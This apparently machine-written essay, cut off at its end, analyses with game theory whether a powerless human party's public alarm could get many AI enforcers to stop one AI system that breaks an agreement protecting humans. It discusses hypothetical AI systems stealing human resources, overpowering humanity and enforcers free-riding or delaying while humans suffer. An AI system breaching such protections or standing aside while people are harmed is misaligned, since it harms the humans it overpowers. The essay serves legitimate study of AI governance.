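# Whether a powerless party's alarm can overcome diffusion of responsibility among many AI enforcers

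## A party without force, many AI enforcers and an alarm

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence expect humans to live alongside many far more capable AI systems, under an agreement that protects human lives, property or freedom. If one AI system breaks the agreement, humans may be unable to stop or punish it, and there is no court or police force above the AI systems to do so. Other AI systems could step in, and humans can publicly report the breach and ask them for help. Would any of them respond, or would each leave the work to the others?

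The petitioner is the protected party that cannot enforce its own rights. An enforcer is an AI system able to stop or punish a breach, and the violator is the AI system accused of one. The petitioner raises the alarm by publicly announcing the breach and asking the enforcers to act.

Nothing like this agreement exists today. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties and belong to the companies that make them. A contract between humans and a human-level AI would be unenforceable at best. They also sort AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, including today's, while high-power systems could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. The petitioner's situation involves AI near the top of that range, because humans who could switch off the violator would not need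 an alarm. No known experiment reproduces this situation, so the evidence has to come from people, states and language models in simpler settings, and some of it may not apply here.

### An agreement with nobody above it

The setting resembles relations between states. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a world in which no AI system has a decisive advantage over the rest and no outside rule of law binds them all. States have lived that way for centuries, and according to a standard theory of international relations, their wars result largely from the lack of any reliable way to commit to peace.

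Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reduces the problem to a small game. An AI system that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc, which humans own. It earns E if it trades for the zinc, S if it steals the zinc and nobody responds, and −P if it steals the zinc and suffers a sanction. Because S > E > −P, the system steals unless it expects the sanction. Thompson then assumes the humans cannot impose the sanction and looks for other restraints, such as their ability to move to a rival AI system. With an alarm, the humans would instead stay where they are and ask the rivals to impose the sanction.

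A similar gap appears in the bargaining model of Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Take an AI that does not care about humans. Let x be the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the AI's independence of human labour and infrastructure, and let γ be the cost humans can impose on it if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources. The AI will accept a deal that leaves humans better off than before only if

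x < 1 − θ + γ

An AI that needs nothing from humans has θ = 1. If humans also cannot hurt it, then γ = 0, so the right-hand side is zero and no such deal is possible. In Mohseni's account, institutions can help by making conflict more harmful to the strong party, which amounts to raising γ. A working alarm would do this by bringing in the force of others.

The problem, as Mohseni points out, is that once humans have lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself can enforce a law that protects them. The question of alignment, whether an AI's goals fit human ones, then applies to the enforcer rather than the violator.

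Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful. She proposes a social contract that gives AI systems legal rights, and expects many separate systems to police one another. If one attempted a takeover, in her view, humans and the other AI systems would share an immediate interest in suppressing it, and AI enforcers could match its speed. They may well share that interest, but it doesn't determine who would act first or bear the burden, and the members of a group can all want something done without any of them doing it.

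### A right to call without a power to punish

A right to call for help may be worth having even when the caller can do nothing if nobody comes. The victim of a breach is often the first to know of it, and by calling publicly can inform every enforcer at once. A call also leaves the judgment to parties other than the victim, which the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius saw as an advantage. As Tsagourias and White recount in *Collective Security*, he held that states could punish grave wrongs even if they had not been injured themselves, and that their wars would be more limited and impartial than a war by the victim. In the eighteenth century, Emer de Vattel held that every foreign power had a right to help an oppressed people who "implore their assistance".

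The closest modern parallel is collective security, which Tsagourias and White define as an arrangement that guarantees the security of each member and of the whole group through common action under prescribed rules. An ordinary defensive alliance guards against outsiders. *Collective security* (Dinstein, 2012) calls collective security "introverted" because it guards against an aggressor from among its own parties. This fits a case where the violator is one of the AI systems bound by the agreement. The petitioner is unusual because the pact protects it even though it contributes no force.

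International law has had outsiders of roughly this kind. Under Article 35 of the United Nations Charter, a non-member state may bring a dispute to which it is a party before the Security Council or the General Assembly if it first accepts the Charter's obligations to settle the dispute peacefully. Article 32 lets it take part in the Council's discussion of the dispute without a vote. Under Article 87, people in trust territories, which other states administered under UN supervision, could send petitions to UN bodies. Those bodies would examine the petitions in consultation with the administering state, which could be the government that a petition complained about.

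These precedents give a weak party the right to ask for help and strong parties the right to provide it, but a duty to provide it is much rarer. Grotius recognised no obligation to fight for strangers, because a state's own preservation might matter more, and Vattel left each nation to decide whether to support a just cause. Members of the United Nations agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but the Council must first determine that a breach of the peace exists, and it may then choose whether all members act or only some. The AI enforcers have no such council. They could promise in advance to answer every alarm, but there is no higher authority to enforce that promise.

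### The terms of the argument

Both sides of the dispute borrow from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its terms "know", "prefer" and "expect" describe here what AI systems reliably do. Mohseni also uses "preferences" in this sense and makes no claim about the systems' inner states.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party would do better by changing only its own choice. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because a driver who switches sides while everyone else keeps left will crash. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and no party can then improve things alone.

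Shared knowledge exists when everyone knows a fact but may not know that the others know it. If a manager tells each employee by private message that the office will close, they all know, but each may think nobody else does. If the manager announces the closure at a meeting, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A focal point is an option that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. Two friends without phones who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can be a focal point even where nobody can strictly enforce it, because it gives millions of separate actors the same expectations.

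In an assurance game, a player does better by acting if enough others act, and worse if they don't. The game is also called a stag hunt, after its standard example, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag without the other gets nothing. Each wants to hunt the stag and only needs to be confident that the other will too.

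A volunteer's dilemma creates the opposite incentive. One actor can take on the burden for everyone, so each prefers that another do it. When the power fails in a street, one call to the electricity company is enough, and every household would rather a neighbour spent the half hour on hold.

Many real jobs fall between these two games. A flood wall may take twenty people to build and then protect every house in the village, including the homes of people who didn't help. Economists call this a threshold public good.

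Diffusion of responsibility is the psychological tendency to feel or take less responsibility for acting when others could act. For example, a passer-by who would help a fallen stranger on an empty road may walk past one in a crowd. This tendency is easy to confuse with the volunteer's dilemma, in which even a clear-headed party may wait because waiting gives it a better outcome. An AI system without the human tendency might therefore still leave the work to others.

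### Ten enforcers

One example can illustrate both arguments. The petitioner alerts ten enforcers to a real breach. Each enforcer's payoff is 100 if the breach is remedied, whether or not that enforcer helped, and 0 if it isn't. Acting reduces an enforcer's payoff by 20, so each enforcer has four possible payoffs.

| The enforcer's choice | The breach ends | The breach stands |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 80 | −20 |
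| Waits | 100 | 0 |

Waiting gives an enforcer 20 more than acting in both columns. An enforcer gains from acting only when its own act moves the group from the right-hand column to the left. If the chance of that is q, acting instead of waiting changes its expected payoff by 100q − 20, so acting is better when q is above one fifth. The alarm can affect a self-interested enforcer's decision only by changing q.

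The example does not specify how many of the ten enforcers must act. If one is enough, the game is a volunteer's dilemma. An enforcer that acts alone gets 80, which is better than the 0 it would get if nobody acted, but the other nine get 100 each. If all ten must act, it is an assurance game. Everyone acting is then an equilibrium, because an enforcer that drops out gets 0 instead of 80. Nobody acting is also an equilibrium, because an enforcer that acts alone would lose 20 and achieve nothing. If the number required is between one and ten, the remedy is a threshold public good.

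The value of 100 is a generous assumption. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems could respect one another's property but not humans' property. If a remedy were worth less than 20 to each enforcer, a purely self-interested enforcer would have no reason to act under any alarm.

The ten enforcers must also make ten separate decisions. Salib and Goldstein note that copies of one AI system with identical goals and the ability to coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker, even if there are millions. Ten copies of one model might all answer the alarm or all ignore it, in which case having ten would not protect against a shared mistake.

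### Two arguments and three measures of success

The argument for the alarm starts with the fact that it is public. Before the alarm, an enforcer that notices the breach cannot tell whether the others have noticed, and may fear acting alone. Afterwards the breach is common knowledge, and all ten enforcers can use the alarm as a focal point for when to act and against whom. If they were only waiting for others to act with them, they now have reason to expect that others will.

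The same publicity is also a reason to doubt that the alarm will work, because each enforcer now knows that nine others have heard it and could answer. If one of them does, an enforcer that waited gets 100 instead of 80. Mohseni finds the same incentive among AI systems that all care about humans to some degree. Help for humans benefits every system that cares, so "each AI prefers that another AI gives".

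The two arguments differ over what an enforcer should conclude from everyone having heard the alarm. Neither depends on the enforcers misunderstanding anything. A third view is that the alarm would matter less than either side supposes, because the AI systems would decide among themselves who responds, if anyone.

To judge between them, we need to define what it means for the alarm to succeed. At a minimum, one enforcer must act. In the volunteer's dilemma, that is also enough. The enforcer who acts loses 20, and the ten together end up 980 better off than if all had waited.

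A harder test is whether enough enforcers act. Suppose it takes three to stop a breach and only two respond. The breach continues, the two responders each lose 20, and the eight that waited lose nothing. After a few such episodes, enforcers would have some reason not to answer the next alarm. A count of how often at least one enforcer responds can therefore look encouraging while the petitioner remains unprotected.

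The enforcers must also respond in time. If the violator needs an hour to seize a city's power stations, and ten enforcers spend that hour waiting for someone else to start, they have failed the petitioner even if all ten act in the second hour. Sekatskaya is probably right that AI enforcers could match a violator's speed once they moved, but we can infer little from that about how long each would wait first. Late punishment is still useful after a small breach because it may deter the next one, but after a large breach it may not help the petitioner at all. Salib and Goldstein make this point about courts, noting that if an AI system broke a promise not to destroy humanity, no human would be left to sue it.

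## The case that a public alarm brings enforcers together

The case for the alarm rests on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), Schelling recalled designing the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported that a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon.

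Schelling applied the same idea to crowds. Members of a mob need to know when to act together. A leader could tell them, but the authorities can arrest a leader. A striking incident can replace the leader because it gives everyone a common signal and some confidence that they won't be acting alone.

An alarm would be an incident of this kind, and its wording could also narrow the choice of response. Suppose the enforcers could cut off the violator's electricity, refuse to trade with it or seize its computers, and each measure works only if six of them take it. Ten willing enforcers could fail by splitting four, three and three. If the petitioner uses the alarm to request one measure at a stated hour, that option stands out. The petitioner needs no authority over the enforcers to do this.

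### Why the call has to be public

In *Rational Ritual*, Michael Chwe (2001) explains how publicity helps people act together. In his example, two colleagues are riding home at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to both to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one hears the shout but doesn't know whether the other did, it is sensible to stay on, even if both heard it and each suspects that the other did. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, both get off.

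An announcement can change behaviour even when everyone already knows the fact announced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already know, and keeps ringing a bell until the messy diners wipe their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped at once if they had seen a clean face, so both wipe at the second ring. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement. Enforcers that had all privately noticed a breach could likewise learn something from an alarm about it.

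Chwe's account of bread in Egypt suggests how a violator might avoid provoking a response. After an attempt to raise the price of a loaf led to major riots in 1977, the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly mixed in cheaper corn flour. People could notice their own loaf shrinking without knowing how many others had noticed. An AI system could likewise erode an agreement through many small breaches, none of them an obvious public event. A public alarm would make those breaches more like the price rise, because enforcers would know that others were aware of them too.

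This argument assumes an assurance game, in which each enforcer wants to act if enough others do. Chwe separates such coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which each person prefers to leave the work to others whatever the others do. Publicity alone doesn't stop free riding. But Chwe adds that sanctions also involve a coordination problem, because a person usually wants to join in a sanction only if others do too. If that holds for AI enforcers, the alarm addresses their real difficulty. The argument still needs a reason for an enforcer to join once the others have, and in the earlier example there is none, because an enforcer gets 100 for waiting and 80 for acting.

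### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, by the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), models a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. The ruler first decides whether to take wealth from one group. Both groups then decide, at the same time, whether to resist. If both resist, the ruler loses power. If only one does, the ruler stays in power and that group ends up worse off than if it had not resisted.

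Suppose the ruler takes 30 from the first group, and each group that resists loses 10. If both resist, the first group recovers its 30, but the second recovers nothing. In a single encounter, the second group therefore stays out. The first group foresees this and gives in, so the ruler can safely rob either group.

When the situation repeats, the second group also has something to lose by staying out. Suppose staying out now gives it an even chance of losing 30 next year. Its expected loss is 15, which is more than the 10 it would lose by resisting, so it should resist as long as it expects the first group to do the same. A ruler who foresees joint resistance leaves both groups alone, so neither has to resist. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because respecting them is in the officials' own interest.

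The repeated game also has worse equilibria. The ruler can share the proceeds with one group in return for its support, or the groups may disagree about which acts go too far. Weingast concludes that citizens will find it hard to settle these differences without something like a constitution or pact that sets the limits in advance. In one of his examples, England in the 1680s, the Tories accepted the Crown's driving their Whig rivals out of the boroughs that elected Parliament. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties combined against him, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 then set down what a king could not do.

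The economist Roger Myerson (2008) describes a related problem between a leader and supporters in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. A leader recruits supporters by promising rewards, but is tempted to keep those rewards after victory. If each supporter deals with the leader separately, the leader can cheat them one by one. A leader can therefore attract more support by setting up a court or council where supporters jointly judge how the leader has treated any of them and can remove the leader. On this reasoning, an AI system that wanted partners might favour a forum where others could hear complaints against it.

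In these models, the people who help are possible future victims. An AI enforcer sees itself that way only if it believes that a violator that gets away with robbing humans may rob AI systems next. It might instead see humans as a separate case and so have no stake in the breach.

### A shared judgment of what counts as a wrong

Weingast's groups also have to agree that the ruler has done wrong. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Weingast took up this problem in *What is Law?* (2011), which models decentralised collective punishment, meaning penalties that ordinary parties impose together with no police to compel them. In the model, two buyers, A and B, pay a seller in advance in every period. The seller can sometimes save the cost of the goods by delivering something worthless. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for a period.

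Let P be the price, c the seller's cost and δ the weight the seller gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. The buyers need each other when

δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

With a price of 100, a δ of 0.9 and a cost per order between about 47 and 64, a boycott by both buyers deters cheating but a boycott by one doesn't. At a cost of 55, for example, an honest seller earns 171 over two periods. A seller that cheats one buyer earns 185.5 if only that buyer withholds its next order, but 145 if both do.

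When a seller cheats only buyer A, buyer B must decide whether to join a boycott, and B may not even agree that A was cheated. Each buyer has its own idea of what the contract required on quality, dates or packaging, and nobody else can reliably predict it. The buyers therefore need what Hadfield and Weingast call a common logic, a public system of reasoning run by an institution that gives one answer in each case. Their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the United States Supreme Court. In the model, the institution has no power to enforce its verdict. It only makes the verdict common knowledge, so that each buyer can expect the other to classify the delivery the same way.

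B also needs a reason to accept the loss from boycotting. The model gives buyers no taste for justice and excludes strategies in which they punish those who fail to punish. Instead, B punishes a wrong against A to keep its own protection. A first boycotts alone for a period and publicly names the institution whose rulings it is following. B joins in the next period if those rulings would protect B well enough too. After that, a buyer that sits out a boycott shows the other that it no longer finds the system worthwhile, and joint punishment ends.

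This works only if the institution's rules protect both buyers and both read its rulings the same way. Rules that protected only A would not attract B. If the buyers could read a ruling differently, one might miss a boycott for that reason alone, and the other could no longer treat the missed boycott as a sign that the system had ended. For AI enforcers, a rule against cutting power to hospitals would probably work better than a rule against harming human interests, because ten systems could more easily agree on whether it had been broken.

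Hadfield and Weingast think that legal order has arisen without a central enforcer in several places, including medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California. But in a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they admit that they cannot yet explain how to build such an order where none exists. The model also does not cover false complaints, which a petitioner might be tempted to make.

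*What is Law?* considers a case with a third buyer, C, in which a boycott by two buyers is still enough. A and B then have no need to protect C. If they belong to an elite and C is a peasant, the common logic could treat a bad delivery as wrongful only when the victim is one of the elite. C gains protection if punishment sometimes requires C's help. The petitioner is in much the same position as C. An alarm can bring enforcers together to defend the rules they share, but the petitioner needs another reason for those rules to cover it. Perhaps the enforcers could not drop the clause on humans without putting the rest of their agreement in doubt.

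### A citizen's cry in Athens

Classical Athens had no public prosecutor and little like a police force. The orator Demosthenes wrote *Against Meidias* after a rich enemy, Meidias, punched him at a festival in 348 BC. In sections 223–225, he tells the jurors that their power comes from the laws, not from strength, youth or weapons. But the laws are only written words, he continues, and will not come running if a wronged citizen cries out. He says they have force when the jurors uphold them for whoever needs them, so each juror should treat a wrong against the laws as a wrong against everyone.

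Shortly before this, Demosthenes reminds the jurors that each of them will walk home from court without looking over his shoulder, trusting that nobody will attack him. A juror who protects Demosthenes therefore also protects himself, and Weingast's second group has the same motive. The court supplied the common verdict that Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need. Jurors also voted together, so none had to face Meidias alone.

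Unlike a powerless petitioner, Demosthenes was wealthy, could prosecute and belonged to the citizen body that judged such cases. Slaves were closer to the petitioner's position. The Athenian law on outrage, which Demosthenes cites in the same speech, also covered slaves, but they had to rely on a citizen to bring the case. Demosthenes and Meidias seem to have settled before the trial, so the speech is better evidence of how an advocate hoped a jury would reason than of what jurors did.

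### When joining a sanction pays

An enforcer that stays out of a successful sanction may lose the trust of those that took part, or be unable to count on their help later. Suppose this lowers its payoff in the ten-enforcer example from 100 to 50.

| The enforcer's choice | The sanction succeeds | The sanction fails or never starts |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 80 | −20 |
| Stays out | 50 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the sanction succeeds, and treat the effect of one enforcer on that chance as negligible. The expected payoff from joining is 80p − 20(1 − p), or 100p − 20. The expected payoff from staying out is 50p. Joining is better when

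100p − 20 > 50p

which means that p must be above 0.4. At a 30% chance of success, joining is worth 10 and staying out 15. At 50%, joining is worth 30 and staying out 25. If the enforcer's own help did raise the chance of success, it would need less confidence than this.

The payoff of 50 for staying out of a successful sanction matters a great deal. If it were 70, an enforcer would need to be about 67% confident before joining. At 80 or more, joining would never be the better choice, and no alarm could change that. The case for the alarm therefore depends on enforcers losing something substantial by standing aside.

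Given these payoffs, an alarm can change whether enforcers join. Suppose the sanction succeeds if at least six of the other nine enforcers join. An enforcer notices the breach and estimates that each of the others has an independent 50% chance of having noticed it. Even if every enforcer that noticed were sure to join, the chance of six or more joining would be only about 25%. The enforcer therefore stays out, as does any other that noticed and reasons the same way.

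If the petitioner writes privately to each enforcer, all ten know of the breach, but none knows about the other letters. Each therefore still puts the chance that six or more others will join at 25% or less, and nobody joins. After a public alarm, every enforcer knows that the others have heard, so its estimate can rise above 25%. If it thinks each of the other nine is 60% likely to join, the chance of six or more joining is about 48%, which is enough for it to join too. It breaks even when that likelihood is about 57%. A modest rise in how likely enforcers think the others are to join can therefore lead all ten to join.

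A public alarm makes a joint response possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every enforcer hears the alarm but expects the rest to ignore it, each does best by ignoring it too. In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, Chwe (2015) gives the example of a march that people will join only if a million others do, so everyone may stay home. Still, *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports experiments in which common knowledge made people more willing to attempt risky joint work.

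Public promises made beforehand may help enforcers settle on the better outcome. Chwe cites the political scientist Gerry Mackie's work on footbinding in China, a custom that persisted because a daughter with unbound feet would struggle to marry while other families still bound their daughters' feet. Reformers founded societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted more than a thousand years and collapsed within a generation. Enforcers could likewise pledge in public, before any breach, to answer a certain kind of alarm. The families had an advantage over enforcers, though, because each pledge directly improved the marriage prospects of other members' children.

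### Why a chain of private messages can fail

Enforcers may need a public alarm even if they can pass the news on privately and confirm that they received it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that even a very long exchange of confirmations may not be enough for people to coordinate.

Suppose there are two enforcers and a 49% chance of a breach. If a breach occurs, the first enforcer's computer sends a message to the second's. The second's computer automatically confirms receipt, the first's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each enforcer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) sets the payoffs during a breach at 2 for each enforcer if both act, −4 for an enforcer that acts alone, and 0 for one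 that does nothing. For acting to be worthwhile, an enforcer therefore needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will act.

If a second enforcer has received no message, either there is no breach or the first message was lost. The chance that there is no breach is about 91%, so the enforcer does nothing.

The next case is a first enforcer that has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either its message was lost, which had a 10% chance, or the message arrived and the reply was lost, which had a 9% chance. So there is about a 53% chance that the second enforcer received nothing and will do nothing. The first enforcer's expected payoff from acting is therefore at most about −1.2, so it does nothing either.

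The second enforcer faces the same odds after sending one confirmation and hearing nothing back. Its confirmation was probably lost, which would leave the first enforcer in the position just described, so the second does nothing. The reasoning repeats at every later step. Even after a hundred confirmations, when both know of the breach, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, neither acts. Making messages more reliable doesn't solve the problem, because the 53% falls towards 50% but never below it.

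Rubinstein's game is a strong warning when an enforcer would lose a lot by acting alone, but a weaker one when the loss would be small. A first enforcer that gets no reply still sees a 47% chance that its message arrived. If it needed only 40% confidence to act, as in the assurance example, that would be enough, and the chain of refusals would break at the second step.

With more than two parties, the form of the alarm matters. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to players who meet in public but never all together. But Coles and Shorrer, in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, find that players may be able to coordinate when the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated. A single broadcast that reaches either everyone or no one meets this condition, unlike ten copies sent over unrelated channels, because an enforcer that hears the broadcast can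 infer that the others have heard it too.

### Whether enforcers need common knowledge

The enforcers may be unable to reach strict common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, explain that a fact can become common knowledge over time only if everyone learns at the same moment that it has become so. Small, uncertain delays are enough to prevent this. An alarm that reached ten AI systems a few milliseconds apart would not create common knowledge, although such a short delay seems unlikely to matter.

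In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2017) argues that rational parties can coordinate without common knowledge. He discusses two generals who will win if they attack together but suffer a catastrophe if one attacks alone. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy's camp. In simple models, such as the email game, no number of messages is enough for them to attack. But Lederman cites several experiments on close variants of the problem in which many people took the risk after a limited number of messages.

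Lederman traces the paradox to an assumption that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational, meaning that each attacks only if he believes the other will. Lederman proves that the generals can be rational, and can believe each other rational through any finite number of levels, and still attack without common belief that they will. A little doubt at a much higher level is enough to allow this. This result weakens the claim that only a public alarm could bring enforcers together, because a good exchange of private messages might also bring them together. It also removes one reason to expect a public alarm to fail.

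A second paper, Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), questions whether even plainly public facts are common knowledge. Two contestants in a game show can see each other and a toy sailboat between them. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, but anyone who presses otherwise pays $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, so the right choice is obvious. But eyesight is inexact. If the margin of error is 10 cm, a mast that looks 300 cm tall to one contestant might look 290 cm tall to the other, who would then have to allow that it looked 280 cm tall to the first. Twenty such steps bring the height down to 100 cm. The contestants therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is tall enough, even if they reason perfectly. Enforcers that each measured the damage from a breach slightly differently would be in the same position.

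Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept this and reply with a weaker idea from the philosopher David Lewis. On their account, a fact is public when a shared situation gives everyone a reason to believe it, a reason to believe that the others have that reason, and so on. Someone can have a good reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. The contestants can't rule out every step of the chain down to 100 cm, but nothing they see gives them a reason to believe it. An alarm posted where each enforcer can see that the others are watching would give them reasons of the kind Lewis describes.

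The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet quantified the weaker requirement in 1989. They call a fact common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. Parties can then coordinate when p is high enough for the risk they face. This explains why a broadcast can succeed where the email exchange fails. Suppose an alarm independently reaches each of ten enforcers with a 95% chance. For an enforcer that hears it, the chance that all nine others heard it too is only 63%, but the chance that at least six of them did is more than 99.9%. If every enforcer that hears the alarm joins, each can be almost certain of success without confirmations or exact timing.

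An enforcer that hears the alarm may still not join. If each one that hears it is 60% likely to join, the chance that at least six of the other nine join is about 41%, barely above the point where joining is worthwhile. If all of them were certain to hear the alarm, the chance would rise to 48%. If instead each one that heard it were 80% likely to join, the chance would be about 85%.

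## The case that each enforcer waits for another

A public alarm reassures an enforcer that needs partners, but it makes acting look less necessary if one enforcer can end the breach alone. In the original example, each enforcer gains 100 from a remedy and loses 20 by acting. Suppose the petitioner writes privately to one enforcer. That enforcer believes nobody else knows, so it thinks the remedy depends on its choice alone, and it acts. If the petitioner instead announces the breach to all ten, none is certain to act. A private letter therefore works better than an announcement here, although private letters failed in the assurance game.

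### How often nobody acts

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this game. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), he observes that it has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the others do. An enforcer should act only if nobody else will.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018) explains in *Yes, I'll do it* that with N enforcers there are N equilibria in which exactly one of them is certain to act. Any of these would suit the petitioner, but the enforcers need some way of knowing which one they are in. If they are all alike and cannot confer, the natural equilibrium to look at is the symmetric one, in which each acts with the same probability. This applies even if the enforcers don't choose at random, as long as they can't predict one another any better than that probability allows.

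Let b be the benefit of a remedy to each enforcer, c the cost of acting, and x the probability that any one enforcer abstains. Acting gives b − c for certain. Waiting gives b unless all the other N − 1 enforcers abstain, which happens with probability x^(N−1). If acting paid more than waiting, all of them would act, and each would then do better by waiting. If waiting paid more, nobody would act, and each would then do better by acting. In equilibrium the two must pay the same:

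b − c = b(1 − x^(N−1))

which gives

x = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody acts if all N abstain, and the probability of that is x^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). With c/b at 0.2, as in the example, the results are:

| Number of enforcers | Chance that a given enforcer acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

The failure rate rises as the group grows, but it levels off. An enforcer does equally well by waiting or acting only if there is exactly a 20% chance that all the *other* enforcers abstain, however many there are. The alarm goes unanswered only if that enforcer abstains too. In a large group it nearly always does, so the failure rate approaches 20%. The average number of responders is about 1.6 whether the group has ten enforcers or a hundred.

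A petitioner with ten potential rescuers gets help from at least one of them 83% of the time. But each enforcer's expected payoff is only 80, the same as if it always acted. Their combined expected payoff is therefore 800, compared with 980 if exactly one acted.

The chance that no enforcer acts is capped at c/b, so the prediction gets much worse when c, the cost of acting, is high. At a cost of 80, a lone enforcer would still always act, but ten would all abstain 78% of the time. Taking on a powerful AI system might well cost that much.

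Rivalry would make acting alone even less attractive. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, reads Thomas Hobbes as assuming that people seek both a high payoff and "eminence", a lead over other people. An enforcer that stops the violator alone ends up with 80 while the other nine have 100. If it cares as much about its standing relative to the others as about its own payoff, acting alone is as bad for it as losing 40 would be if it cared only about its payoff. The failure rate of a large group would then approach 40% instead of 20%. AI systems competing for computing power could easily have this kind of motive.

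According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically don't support the prediction that larger groups fail more often. The table suggests why. In equilibrium, each enforcer in a group of a hundred acts only 1.6% of the time. If each acted 5% of the time, out of error or conscience, the chance that nobody acted would be 0.6%. Kopányi-Peuker notes that a model with enough error in people's choices makes the intuitive prediction that a larger group is more likely to produce a volunteer.

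### How long the breach lasts

The calculation so far applies to a breach that ends before any enforcer can see what the others have done. If the breach continues, each enforcer can delay in the hope that another will step in, which economists call a war of attrition.

Suppose the breach costs each enforcer d per day until somebody stops it. Whoever stops it pays c, and it ends at once. Let each enforcer act at a constant rate λ, so that its chance of acting during a short interval h is λh. An enforcer that waits for one more such interval suffers further damage of dh. It also has a chance of (N − 1)λh that one of the others acts in the meantime, which would save it c. In the symmetric equilibrium, the loss and the expected saving must be equal:

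dh = (N − 1)λhc

so each enforcer acts at the rate

λ = d/((N − 1)c)

The group as a whole acts at the rate Nλ. The average wait for an event with a constant rate is one divided by that rate, so

expected delay = (N − 1)c/(Nd)

*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) uses the same balance in a more general model, where players lose by waiting because they value a remedy less the later it comes.

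With c at 20 and d at 2, a single enforcer acts immediately, two take 5 days on average, and ten take 9. The average never exceeds 10 days, however large the group. Delays vary widely, and with ten enforcers there is about a 14% chance that nobody has acted after 18 days. Each enforcer's expected loss is 20, the same as if it had acted at the start, so the ten together expect to lose 200, compared with 20 if one of them had acted at the start.

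The formula doesn't include the petitioner's losses. A breach might be ruining the humans while each enforcer loses only 0.5 a day, and ten enforcers would then take 36 days on average. I expect this to be the normal case when the enforcers care little about the petitioner's welfare.

The formula also has no term for how fast the enforcers think. If ten enforcers reconsider once a day, the chance that at least one acts on a given day is about 10%. If they reconsider every hour, they have 24 times as many opportunities to act, but waiting an hour harms each of them only a twenty-fourth as much as waiting a day, so each is correspondingly less willing to act in any one hour. The chance of a response within the day barely changes. Similarly, *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) finds that shortening the time between decisions makes each member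 more reluctant at every decision, and that some inefficiency remains even as that time approaches zero. Faster AI systems would end the breach sooner only if their speed also changed c or d, for instance by making the violator easier to stop.

Many breaches end on their own. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) models a waiting game with a fixed end, in which people stop helping once too little harm is left to prevent. Suppose a breach lasts 50 days and does each enforcer 2 units of harm a day, while stopping it does 20 units of harm to whoever acts. After day 40, an enforcer would prevent less harm to itself than it would suffer by acting, so nobody acts. But the chance that none of ten enforcers acts by day 40 is only about 1%, compared with 17% when they choose once and at the same moment. When enforcers can watch one another, the main risk is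 therefore delay rather than inaction. If the violator finishes before they can see who has acted, they face the one-off choice again, with its higher risk that nobody acts.

### When some enforcers can act more cheaply

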